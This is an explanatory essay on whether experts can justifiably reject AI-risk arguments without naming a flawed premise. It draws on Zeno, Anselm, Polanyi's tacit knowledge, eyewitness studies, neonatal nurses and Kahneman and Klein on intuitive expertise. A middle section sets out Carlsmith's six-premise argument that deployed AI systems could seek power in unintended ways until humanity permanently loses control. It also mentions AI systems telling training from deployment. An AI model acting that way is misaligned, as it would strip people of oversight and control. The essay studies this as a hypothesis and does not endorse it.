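# Expert judgment without a stated rebuttal: when rejecting an AI risk argument is warranted though no flaw can be named

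## What does it mean to reject an argument without naming its flaw?

Inarticulate rejection means judging that an argument fails without being able to say which premise or step is wrong. It matters in the debate over artificial intelligence because some researchers say that arguments that advanced AI could kill everyone or end human control of the future are wrong, but don't explain why. Critics tend to infer that these researchers have no answer. A defender can reply that someone who has built AI systems for twenty years may know things about them that she cannot put into words. The critics and the defender could each be right about different researchers. Inarticulate rejection is easier to understand in older cases, where hardly anyone doubts that the argument's conclusion is false.

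### Two proofs that almost nobody believes

Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, left several arguments against motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes* illustrates one with Atalanta, the fast runner of Greek myth, running for a bus. Before she reaches the stop she must get halfway, before that a quarter of the way, before that an eighth, and so on without end. Her run therefore contains infinitely many stretches, each of finite length. On this argument, covering them all must take an infinite time, so she never arrives. The same reasoning applies to any moving object and any distance, so all motion would be impossible.

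Diogenes the Cynic is said to have answered Zeno's argument that nothing moves by silently standing up and walking. That is a good answer to whether things move, but it does not identify a flaw in the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who rejects Zeno's proof still "owes an account of what is wrong" with it.

It took more than two thousand years to reach today's standard account of where Zeno's argument against motion goes wrong. Aristotle complained, in a passage that the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* reprints, that Zeno's arguments "cause so much trouble to those who try to answer them". He answered that the path has only a potential infinity of parts, meaning that one could go on dividing it forever, but the divisions actually made at any moment are finite in number. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno’s Paradoxes*,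 scholars generally accepted this until the late nineteenth century. The standard answer today is that the path does contain an actual infinity of places, and that Zeno was wrong to assume this is too many to pass through in a finite time, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … comes to exactly 1. This solution won acceptance about two hundred years after Newton and Leibniz invented calculus in the late 1600s.

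For over two thousand years, people were right to believe that runners arrive, despite Zeno's argument that they cannot, even though they either could not find its flaw or, on the modern view, found the wrong one. (Aristotle's reply may have been good enough for the argument as Zeno meant it.) A critic who offers a rebuttal may have the wrong one, and so is not automatically better placed to judge an argument than a critic who offers none.

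A trick sum makes the same point faster. Take 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, going on for ever. Put the terms in pairs:

(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0 + 0 + … = 0

Now place the brackets differently:

1 − (1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …)

The bracket holds the original endless sum, which has just come out as 0, so the total is 1 − 0 = 1. Therefore 1 = 0. Most people are certain that something is wrong here well before they know what. The argument assumes, without saying so, that an endless sum always has a value. In the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy's nineteenth-century theory, such a sum has a value only if its running totals close in on a single number. The totals for Atalanta's halves run 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and close in on 1. Here they alternate between 1 and 0, so the sum has no value and neither way of bracketing it proves anything.

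### Russell's remark

A favourite example among philosophers is Anselm of Canterbury's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God. Anselm argued that God is a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. If such a being did not exist, one could conceive of a greater one, the same being but existing, which is absurd, so God must exist. A Level Philosophy and Religion's *The Ontological Argument* quotes Bertrand Russell's 1945 remark that it is easier to feel convinced that this argument "must be fallacious than it is to find out precisely where the fallacy lies".

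*Russell and the Ontological Argument* (Landini 2009) traces how Russell changed his mind about the argument. In 1894, on his way back from buying a tin of tobacco, Russell threw it in the air and exclaimed, "Great God in Boots!—the ontological argument is sound!" By 1905 he thought that a later version, close to Descartes's, was valid but proved nothing, because it assumed that there is exactly one most perfect being. Later still he called the argument invalid. Landini thinks Russell could have reconciled the two diagnoses. Russell's history gives mixed support for trusting a strong feeling about an argument, since his conviction that this one failed outlasted his first account of why, but he had once felt just as vividly that it succeeded.

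Other philosophers have not agreed on the flaw either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* lists seven rival proposals for the key mistake, among them that existence is not a property, that the concept of God is incoherent, and that the argument presupposes what it sets out to prove. It adds that almost all of them require assumptions far more controversial than anything a non-believer needs to reject the argument. Naming the flaw can therefore commit a critic to a theory of existence or language that is less certain than her verdict, and a careful person might decline to name one for that reason alone.

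### What a false conclusion tells you

An argument's premises are the statements it starts from, and its conclusion is the statement they are meant to support. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but it is not sound because the premises are false.

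Now suppose an argument is valid, with premises P1 to Pn, and its conclusion is false. If every premise were true the conclusion would be true as well, and it isn't. So:

not-P1, or not-P2, or … or not-Pn

A person can know that at least one of an argument's premises is false without knowing which one. Similarly, a bookkeeper whose columns do not balance knows that some entry is wrong before she finds it. Someone who is also unsure whether the argument is valid has to allow for another possibility, that some step does not follow. Stopping at this point is neither irrational nor evasive, because the reasoning is complete.

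Identifying which premise of an argument is false takes more knowledge than recognizing that at least one is. *Anselm's ontological argument*, a University of Notre Dame text, gives an example in which three independent premises lead to a false conclusion. One premise is that a certain computer program guarantees victory in every game of chess. The other two look uncontroversial, so the claim about the program is the one to reject. This kind of elimination works when a person is much less sure of one premise than of the others. Zeno's critics could not use it because each of his premises looked plausible.

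Inferring that an argument has a false premise because its conclusion is false also requires already knowing that the conclusion is false. Diogenes had as good a reason as anyone could have to reject Zeno's conclusion that motion is impossible, because he could get up and walk. Nobody can settle what AI systems will do in the coming decades with such a simple demonstration. Whether an expert is justified in rejecting an AI risk argument this way therefore depends largely on where she got her confidence that its conclusion is false.

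### An AI risk argument in six premises

"Which premise is wrong?" is a fair question only if the argument has premises one can point to. Many statements of the worry about AI are too loose for that. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is a useful exception. In plain words, his six premises are that by 2070:

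1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that grasp what gaining power over people would let them do.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways, whatever they meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
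4. Some of the deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, with very damaging results (over a trillion dollars' worth, say).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so he needs the sixth premise, that losing control would be such a catastrophe.

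Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones hold. A critic who answers premise 4 by saying that nobody will ever build such systems has therefore denied premise 1. To deny premise 4, she must grant the first three and explain why nothing very bad happens. The argument is valid, because if all six premises hold, the catastrophe has happened, so any flaw must lie in the premises. Carlsmith treats them as more or less probable, so a critic can object that one is unlikely without claiming that it is false. She can also object that a premise is too vague to judge, for example because it doesn't specify how much harder "much harder" is. Carlsmith himself calls the claims "imprecisely operationalized", and this may explain some failures to name the faulty premise.

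Carlsmith says that his argument is not the only version of the worry. He puts less weight than some other writers on AI capabilities increasing very suddenly, on systems that rapidly improve themselves, and on a single actor coming to dominate the world. An expert who finds those ideas absurd may have a good objection to another writer's argument but none yet to Carlsmith's. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists Carlsmith's six premises alongside its own claims, which it describes as closely related but not identical. One of its claims, that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, is not among Carlsmith's premises. A critic might reasonably doubt that claim without objecting to any of his.

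### Rejecting, doubting and rebutting

Someone who says "This is wrong" about an argument may mean at least three things. She may be rejecting the conclusion, meaning that she thinks it is false. She may only doubt the argument, finding it unpersuasive but taking no view on whether its conclusion is true. Or she may be offering a rebuttal, which means pointing to a premise or step and giving a reason against it.

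Rejecting an argument doesn't require rejecting its conclusion, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. Every statement in it was true when he was alive, but the argument is invalid because someone who isn't a pope, such as a gardener, could live there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports fairly wide agreement that no known version of Anselm's argument for God's existence is persuasive, even among believers in God, who accept its conclusion.

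Carlsmith, who remains worried about AI risk, rebuts one popular argument for it. The argument is that the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be wary of building anything more intelligent than themselves. He calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight" and names two flaws. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice was never in their hands. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI. A sceptical expert who made the same two points would have shown that this argument is weak but not that the risk is small, though her audience might well conclude that it is.

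### Four people who say "this is wrong"

Suppose four people see the proof that 1 = 0. A mathematician senses a problem at the second set of brackets before she can say what it is. Her reaction is trained intuition, a judgment that comes to mind without reasoning because practice has taught the person to recognise patterns. It draws on tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Her brother reads only the last line and rejects the proof, as he rejects any argument with such an outlandish conclusion. A colleague is busy and will not read it. The colleague's teenage son tries to, but cannot follow it because he has never learned what the three dots mean. If asked, all four will correctly say that the proof is wrong, so their answers don't show which of them noticed a problem in it.

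Nobody knows that the AI argument's conclusion is false in the way we know that 1 is not 0, so it matters a great deal which of the four is behind a rejection. A researcher who has trained many models may react to premise 3 as the mathematician reacted to the brackets. A habit of dismissing extreme claims, by contrast, will usually give the right answer, since most predictions of the end of the world have been false, but it would give the same answer if this prediction were true. Unwillingness to engage can be sensible, because time is short and many arguments do not deserve an afternoon, but someone who has not read an argument can hardly base a verdict on its content.

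An intelligent person may still be unable to engage with an argument. Carlsmith's premises cover machine learning, the incentives of companies, competition between them and, at the end, a question of ethics. I doubt that anyone is an expert in all of these. An engineer may be an excellent judge of premise 3 but have no more insight into premise 5 than most people.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. The same researcher might have a real feel for how training goes, dismiss premise 5 because it sounds like a film, and never have read the pages on competition. All she says is that the argument is wrong. She may not know how much of that judgment comes from her years of practice, because a trained perception and a habitual "no" can both feel like a plain sense that something is off.

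## Why can experts know more than they can say?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who moved to a chair in social studies in 1948, gave the best-known account of knowledge that people cannot put into words in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). The later book starts from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Holton 1992, *Michael Polanyi and the History of Science*).

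One of Polanyi's examples is riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, states the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. When the bicycle tips by an angle α at speed v, the rider must steer towards the side it is falling to, along a curve of radius r, where

r ∝ v²/α

Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and nobody learns to ride by memorising it. Polanyi adds that a person can have an entirely wrong idea of how she keeps her balance and still ride. So if an expert explains a skilled judgment badly, that is weak evidence that the judgment is wrong.

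### From the clues to the whole

Polanyi explained such cases by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. Someone who recognises a friend in a crowd attends to the face. She is also aware of the spacing of the eyes, the set of the mouth and much else, but only through what they contribute to the face, and she could not list them. In Polanyi's terms, she attends from the clues to the whole they form. She could look directly at some of the clues, but she cannot notice others at all, such as the pull of her own eye muscles.

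Polanyi also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when questioned. The psychologist Eriksen challenged the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960.

If clues work only while a person attends through them to something else, focusing on the clues themselves should disrupt the performance, and Polanyi thought it did. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can find himself unable to play, and anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to her lips will hear it become a meaningless sound. But the damage need not last. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, grants that studies of people's movements can identify some of the parts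 of a skill, and that taking a whole apart deepens a person's understanding if she then puts it back together. He did not think that tacit knowledge could never be put into words.

His account also explains why people learn skills largely by example, along with connoisseurship, the ability to judge things by eye, ear or taste. A textbook can list symptoms, but a medical student has to learn at the bedside what they look like. Her teacher can show her cases, but she has to work out for herself what they have in common, and once she has, she can't state it either.

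All this shows how an unexplained judgment can be correct, but not how often. Holton, a historian of science who knew Polanyi, complained that Polanyi never quite admitted that scientists' hunches are usually wrong, though he must have seen this in his own career. Holton thought that a major scientist is almost by definition someone whose hunches work out often enough. Whether practice gives people hunches like that depends a good deal on how predictable their subject is and whether they find out when they are wrong.

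### Which tacit knowledge could people put into words?

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge people could state but don't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, assume everyone has it, or haven't been asked the right question. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in that community. One example is knowing how to cycle in a particular city's traffic, which includes knowing what local drivers will tolerate.

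People can put relational knowledge into words with enough effort. Scientists can describe somatic knowledge, as in Polanyi's formula, but the description does little to help someone trying to perform the skill. Collins thinks nobody knows how to write collective knowledge down, partly because it changes as the community does.

An AI researcher's doubts about an argument could draw on relational or collective knowledge. She may remember training runs in which a feared problem never appeared, and have told nobody because failed predictions are rarely enough for a paper. A good interviewer could quickly learn this from her by asking. She may also have absorbed her colleagues' sense of which ideas to take seriously. That sense is harder to state, and it may reflect fashion in the field as much as evidence.

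People can evidently describe much of what they see in a face, more than Polanyi's favourite example suggests. *Let's talk about faces* describes an experiment in which pairs of people had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, but could compare them only by talking. They were right 72% of the time, and their accuracy was about 10% lower than that of individuals who saw both photographs together.

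### Does the account extend to arguments?

Polanyi's account may extend to judging a long argument, though that does not look much like the skills and acts of recognition he based it on. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of research proposals may sense by the second page that a new one will fail, because it resembles many that did.

Chess is a closer parallel, because a line of play, like an argument, is a series of explicit steps, and a weaker player sees the same board as a master. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) report that grand masters can quickly judge whether a line is promising or fruitless. Experience lets them see where it is heading before they have worked through it.

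Polanyi had a more general reason for thinking that tacit knowledge matters to arguments. He held that no statement can convince anyone who doesn't understand it, and that all understanding is tacit. Carlsmith's third premise, for example, is that safe systems will be "much harder" to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. The premise is explicit, but a reader's idea of what "much harder" means in a laboratory depends on what she has seen go wrong there, and she may not be able to put that into words.

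The objection to this is that an argument, unlike a face, is already in words. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's argument fails can ask whether she believes each of his six premises. Similarly, a chess master who calls a line fruitless can usually play it out until the problem appears on the board.

The objection is a good one, but while tacit knowledge explains quite well why an expert might be unable to say *why* a premise is false, it explains much less well why she can't say *which* premise is false. If she doubts the argument because of her years of training models, her doubt should be strongest at the premises about training models, and she needs no theory to point to them. Polanyi's account would lead us to expect that she could pick out the third premise, for example, without being able to say why it is false.

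An expert might be unable to point to one premise because her doubt is spread over all of them. If she gives each of Carlsmith's six premises an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, she gives the conclusion a chance of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Or she may distrust the argument as a whole because it reminds her of others that failed. She can still explain her doubt by giving her six rough probabilities in the first case, or by naming the similar arguments in the second.

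### Does explaining a judgment spoil it?

Going through premises one by one is a fair test only if people can report the reasons for their judgment, and can do so without impairing it. Psychologists have found problems with both assumptions.

The title of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reverses Polanyi's phrase. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of several pairs of nylon stockings, not knowing that the pairs were identical. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers cited the quality of the stockings and denied that position had affected their choice. They sincerely but mistakenly gave the sort of reason that normally explains such a choice.

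Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported in 1991 that giving reasons can also make a judgment worse. They had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it agreed less with expert tasters than students who simply tasted and rated. One plausible explanation is that those who wrote reasons gave too much weight to whatever was easy to name. The students were not trained tasters, however, and writing reasons might have distorted the ratings less for someone with a better vocabulary for describing jam.

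A better-tested result concerns faces. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Half of them then wrote a description of the robber while the rest did an unrelated writing task, and everyone tried to pick him out of a line-up of eight photographs. Those who had described him did much worse, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

Later studies found smaller effects, so a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment using a plan registered in advance. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, used the original 44-second video. Participants spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, and twenty minutes on a crossword. The first plan mistakenly put the crossword after the writing instead of before it. When a laboratory noticed the mistake,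 the group ran a second round in the intended order, which showed how much the timing matters. The table shows by how many percentage points describing the robber changed the share of people who picked him out.

| When people described the robber | Original study | Replication | 95% confidence interval | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video, with a puzzle before the line-up | −22 | −4.01 | −7.15 to −0.87 | 31 |
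| After a puzzle, just before the line-up | −25 | −16.31 | −20.47 to −12.14 | 22 |

Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, took these results as unequivocal support for verbal overshadowing. They do show that describing the robber made people less likely to pick him, but this may be because the describers remembered him less well or because they became more reluctant to pick anyone. Every line-up contained the robber, so the experiments could not fully separate these explanations. Among people who got it wrong, the describers were less likely to accuse an innocent man and more likely to say that the robber was not there, as one would expect if they had become more cautious.

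The difference matters well beyond police work. Discrimination is the ability to respond differently to true and false claims. A witness who rejects every line-up will never accuse an innocent man, but she has no discrimination. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, measured discrimination by adding line-ups without the robber. Among people who wrote their descriptions straight after the video, 52% identified the robber, against 49% of those who wrote none. They picked an innocent suspect an estimated 9% of the time, against 11%. Neither discrimination nor the reliability of people's choices differed significantly between the two groups. Discrimination did fall when people wrote their descriptions twenty minutes later. This may be because later descriptions contained fewer distinctive features of the robber's face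 relative to generic ones, as a further experiment found.

It is unclear how far this applies to arguments. A witness has only her memory to rely on, and a poor description may interfere with it, whereas a reader can reread the argument. The argument is also already in words, unlike what the witness remembers. As a precaution, an interviewer can still ask for the expert's overall verdict, and how confident she is in it, before asking for reasons. If her verdict changes after she gives them, the interviewer will have a record of the original.

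### The nurses who could not say how they knew

The strongest evidence that experts can recover reasons they could not at first give comes from hospital nurses who care for premature or seriously ill newborns. Kahneman and Klein describe how the researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could detect that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before its blood tests came back positive. When asked how they did it, the nurses could not say.

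The researchers then asked about specific incidents instead. As the nurses went back over particular babies, they described a range of cues and patterns. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Those few are some evidence that the nurses weren't making up reasons to satisfy an interviewer, because made-up reasons would more likely have matched the signs in their textbooks.

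Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital. They then built a programme to teach new nurses the early signs, and it spread widely through the profession. Much of what the nurses knew was relational in Collins's terms, because they could state it once someone asked about the right things.

We can't tell how often the nurses raised the alarm over babies who were well from a collection that includes only the cases they got right. A later study also covered their mistakes.

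### How cognitive task analysis works

Such interviewing is called cognitive task analysis, which is a family of methods for drawing out the cues and circumstances behind a skilled person's judgments. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used one of them, the critical decision method, to interview 19 nurses from three hospitals for an hour and a half to two hours each. The subject was necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a newborn's bowel becomes infected and dies. It kills between 20% and 40% of the babies who get it. Early detection is critical, but most babies in intensive care show at least one of the early signs at some point without having the disease.

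1. **Choose a real case.** The interviewer asked the nurse for an incident in which she suspected the disease and turned out to be right. She did not ask how nurses detect it in general.
2. **Build a timeline.** Together they put the events in order.
3. **Go back through it.** At different points on the timeline, the interviewer asked what the nurse had been thinking, what she had suspected and what she had judged to be happening.
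4. **Ask for failures.** The nurse then described a case in which she suspected the disease wrongly, and one in which she missed it or blamed something else.
5. **Divide and label the accounts.** Militello split each story wherever the nurse's view of the baby had changed, which gave 117 segments. For each one a coder recorded the cues, how worried the nurse was, whether she suspected the disease and what she did. Two people coded a sample of 24 segments separately. They agreed closely about cues and worry, and less well about actions.
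6. **Compare across nurses.** Militello counted which cues went with which level of worry. A swelling belly, for example, came up in 29% of the segments with the lowest level of worry and 45% of those at the next level.

The nursing textbooks of the time mostly listed signs, but the interviews produced something closer to a procedure. An experienced nurse who sees one or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, starts watching for more. If two or more of them occur together with signs of infection, such as a change in the baby's colour or activity, she will usually call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A baby with a late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, needs a doctor immediately. Almost any of the signs has a harmless explanation when it occurs alone, so the nurses judged by the combination and by what was normal for that baby.

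One of the infection cues on Militello's final list is "look of the baby". Even after two hours of careful questions, the nurses could recognise this look but not describe it.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses, who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and the five less experienced ones, who averaged two. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the strategies. Alternatively, the interviews may have captured what all the nurses shared and missed whatever the more experienced ones had learned in their extra eight years. With only five nurses in the less experienced group, the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

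Researchers have used the method with doctors too. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support* describes interviews in which ten specialists each went through a recent case they had found hard to diagnose or treat. There is not much evidence, though. A review of the method's use in nursing, *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, found only eight separate studies.

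### What silence tells, before and after

When first asked to explain her judgment, a nurse who could detect infections would have been as silent as one who was guessing, so her silence at that point is very little evidence of whether she had the skill. The same is true of an AI researcher who tells a journalist that an argument about extinction is wrong but can't answer when asked which premise is false.

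An interviewer could do better by borrowing from Militello. The interviewer could ask the researcher to recall a plan or forecast that once gave her the same feeling, and to describe what she noticed first, what she expected and what happened. The interviewer could also ask about a time when the feeling misled her, before asking where in the argument the feeling gets stronger.

An interview like that should make it possible to tell a skilled judge from a guesser. The nurses described cues, cases and some of their own mistakes. If the researcher can't name a cue, a past case or a premise that troubles her more than the rest, it is more likely that her verdict has little basis. It could still have one, because some cues may never reach awareness, as with the syllables that came before a shock, or because an unskilled interviewer may have asked the wrong questions.

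The opposite danger is that she gives false reasons. Two hours with an attentive listener put some pressure on anyone to find something to say, and the shoppers gave false reasons for their choice of stockings with far less encouragement. Militello's nurses also knew how each case had ended, which could have made the signs that fitted the outcome easier to remember than the ones that didn't. Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers cannot expect people to explain their own decisions accurately, and they treat what people say in such interviews as a basis for inferring how they decided.

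So the reasons experts give need checking. One way is to ask other experts separately and see whether they mention the same cues, as Crandall and Gamblian did at their second hospital. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a plan to have both experienced and novice nurses judge the validity and usefulness of a profile drawn from such interviews. Agreement is limited evidence, however, because people who trained together may share a mistaken explanation. The better check is to see whether the cues predict what happens. With infections, this is possible within days, by seeing whether babies with the signs fall ill. An AI researcher can similarly test her cues about how training usually goes in the next training run, but she has no such test for her sense of whether humanity will keep control of the AI it builds.

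## When does practice make unexplained judgment reliable?

The neonatal nurses could learn from their work because sick babies gave early signs, and a nurse who worried about a baby found out within days whether she was right. Many other professionals can't learn this way but still have strong feelings about their cases. Kahneman and Klein tried to work out whose intuitions deserve trust. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had spent much of his career studying skilled experts, while Kahneman had spent much of his studying errors.

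### The fire officer and the army interviewer

Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells a story from Klein's research. A crew twice sprayed water at flames in the corner of a living room, with no effect. Their lieutenant noticed that the room had become much hotter and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed a minute after they had gathered outside.

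People retell that story because the lieutenant was right, so it is weak evidence of how often such feelings are right. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) provides more systematic evidence. It reports interviews with 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 156 decisions they made while commanding difficult fires. The researchers expected commanders to choose between two options, but they found signs of any comparison in fewer than 12% of the decisions. In over 80%, the commander recognised the fire as a familiar type and saw straight away what to do. The interviewers looked for deliberate comparison first and asked about other ways of deciding only when they could not find it, so they probably missed few comparisons. But they were studying how commanders decide, and did not score the decisions for accuracy.

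Kahneman's formative experience was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in 1955. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt strongly that he knew the man and could predict how he would do in combat. Statistics from the training school later showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet Kahneman noticed that he was just as confident about the next candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

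### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein start from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition to explain why the commanders could have real skill when the interviewer had none. Simon, who studied chess players, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back information stored in the expert's memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing the same sort of thing as a small child who sees that an animal is a dog.

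Simon and his colleague William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, and that learning them takes about ten years of serious play. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes the experiment behind this idea. Masters who glanced at a position from a real game recalled it much more accurately than novices did, but when the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the masters did no better than anyone else. The masters had learned what chess games look like, rather than having better memories in general.

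If intuition is recognition, it can be reliable only under two conditions:

1. **The environment has to contain usable cues.** Kahneman and Klein call a setting a high-validity environment if it has stable links between what people can observe and what happens next.
2. **The person has to have had enough opportunity to learn them.** This takes long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

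A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, so a fire commander has something to learn. Public information about a company gives hardly any sign of where its share price is going, because traders would already have acted on any such sign and moved the price. A stockbroker therefore cannot learn to predict share prices from this information, even after thirty years of watching the market. A high-validity environment can still be very uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but she can learn which bets are favourable.

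Meeting both conditions does not guarantee skill. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which young players would succeed, yet many still gave too much weight to how a player looked. A judgment can also be correct when the conditions are unmet. A stockbroker who feels that a share will fall may be right, and may have a good argument, but he can't offer his thirty years of experience as the reason to believe him.

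### Clinicians against formulas

The sceptical tradition that Kahneman belongs to goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, most of them clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from success at college to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the professionals had. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons in 2000. The formulas did better in 63 and the professionals in 8, with no real difference in the other 65.

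Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' real diagnoses to do this, so each formula was a simplified copy of one person's judgment. In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula agreed better with the real diagnoses than the psychologist did.

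The gains were small. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the real diagnoses and 1 means perfect agreement, the psychologists averaged 0.28 and their formulas 0.31. Goldberg's mathematics shows where the difference came from. In simplified form:

accuracy of the psychologist = (accuracy of the formula × how closely the psychologist followed it) + insight beyond the formula

With the average figures from his study, this comes to roughly:

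0.28 ≈ (0.31 × 0.77) + 0.04

The last term matters for anyone who defends judgment that experts can't put into words. Psychologists at the time believed that an expert had to read this test as a whole pattern, and that no simple sum of scores could replace her. The 0.04 includes whatever experts saw by reading it that way. They did see something, but they lost about 0.07 by departing from their own formulas, which was more than they gained. Goldberg attributes the loss to ordinary inconsistency, since people get tired, bored and distracted and judge the same case differently on different days.

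Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the figure to 0.35, better than the typical formula, because different people's random errors tend to cancel out. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all of them share.

Kahneman and Klein do not think these results show that experts are incompetent. Most of the comparisons came from low-validity environments, where the formulas were often wrong too. A formula does better in such environments because it detects weak cues and uses them consistently. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians missed a strong cue that a formula used. People are normally good at finding strong cues if they get enough cases and quick feedback. We can therefore infer little about fire commanders from the psychologists' poor performance.

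### Which professions develop real skill?

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about expertise largely because they had studied different professions. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Those who studied thinking had concentrated on subjects like physics. Kahneman and Klein report how he sorted the professions:

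| Good performance | Poor performance | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Nurses |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Stockbrokers | Physicians |
| Chess masters, test pilots | Court judges, intelligence analysts | Auditors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | |

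The professions that did well tended to have predictable outcomes, a lot of practice and good feedback. It also helped if they judged something stable, such as soil, rather than something that changes, such as a defendant's behavior. Intelligence and education do not explain why some professions did better than others, since there is no reason to think that grain inspectors are more intelligent than psychiatrists.

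Political forecasters are among the experts who perform poorly. Philip Tetlock collected long-term forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated, experienced specialists. After fifteen years, their long-range political forecasts had proved no more accurate than those of untrained people who read the newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. As an example, they suggest that the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody can specify, if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

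That conclusion goes further than Tetlock's result. The specialists would also have failed to beat the newspaper readers if useful cues existed but feedback came too slowly for anyone to learn them. Either way, a specialist's experience hasn't taught her to foresee the distant political future, so the difference doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to trust her unexplained feeling about it. A bigger problem is that Tetlock needed fifteen years to find out that the specialists did no better. In a new field nobody has such a record, so people have to estimate how predictable the field is before they know how well anyone predicts it.

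### Why being sure is not enough

Kahneman and Klein say that skilled intuitions don't feel different from unskilled ones. In one of their examples, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents at once, as easily as they would think of a right answer. A few seconds' checking shows that the ball costs 5 cents, but about half the students at top universities such as MIT and Princeton got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

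People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can therefore make someone very confident. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

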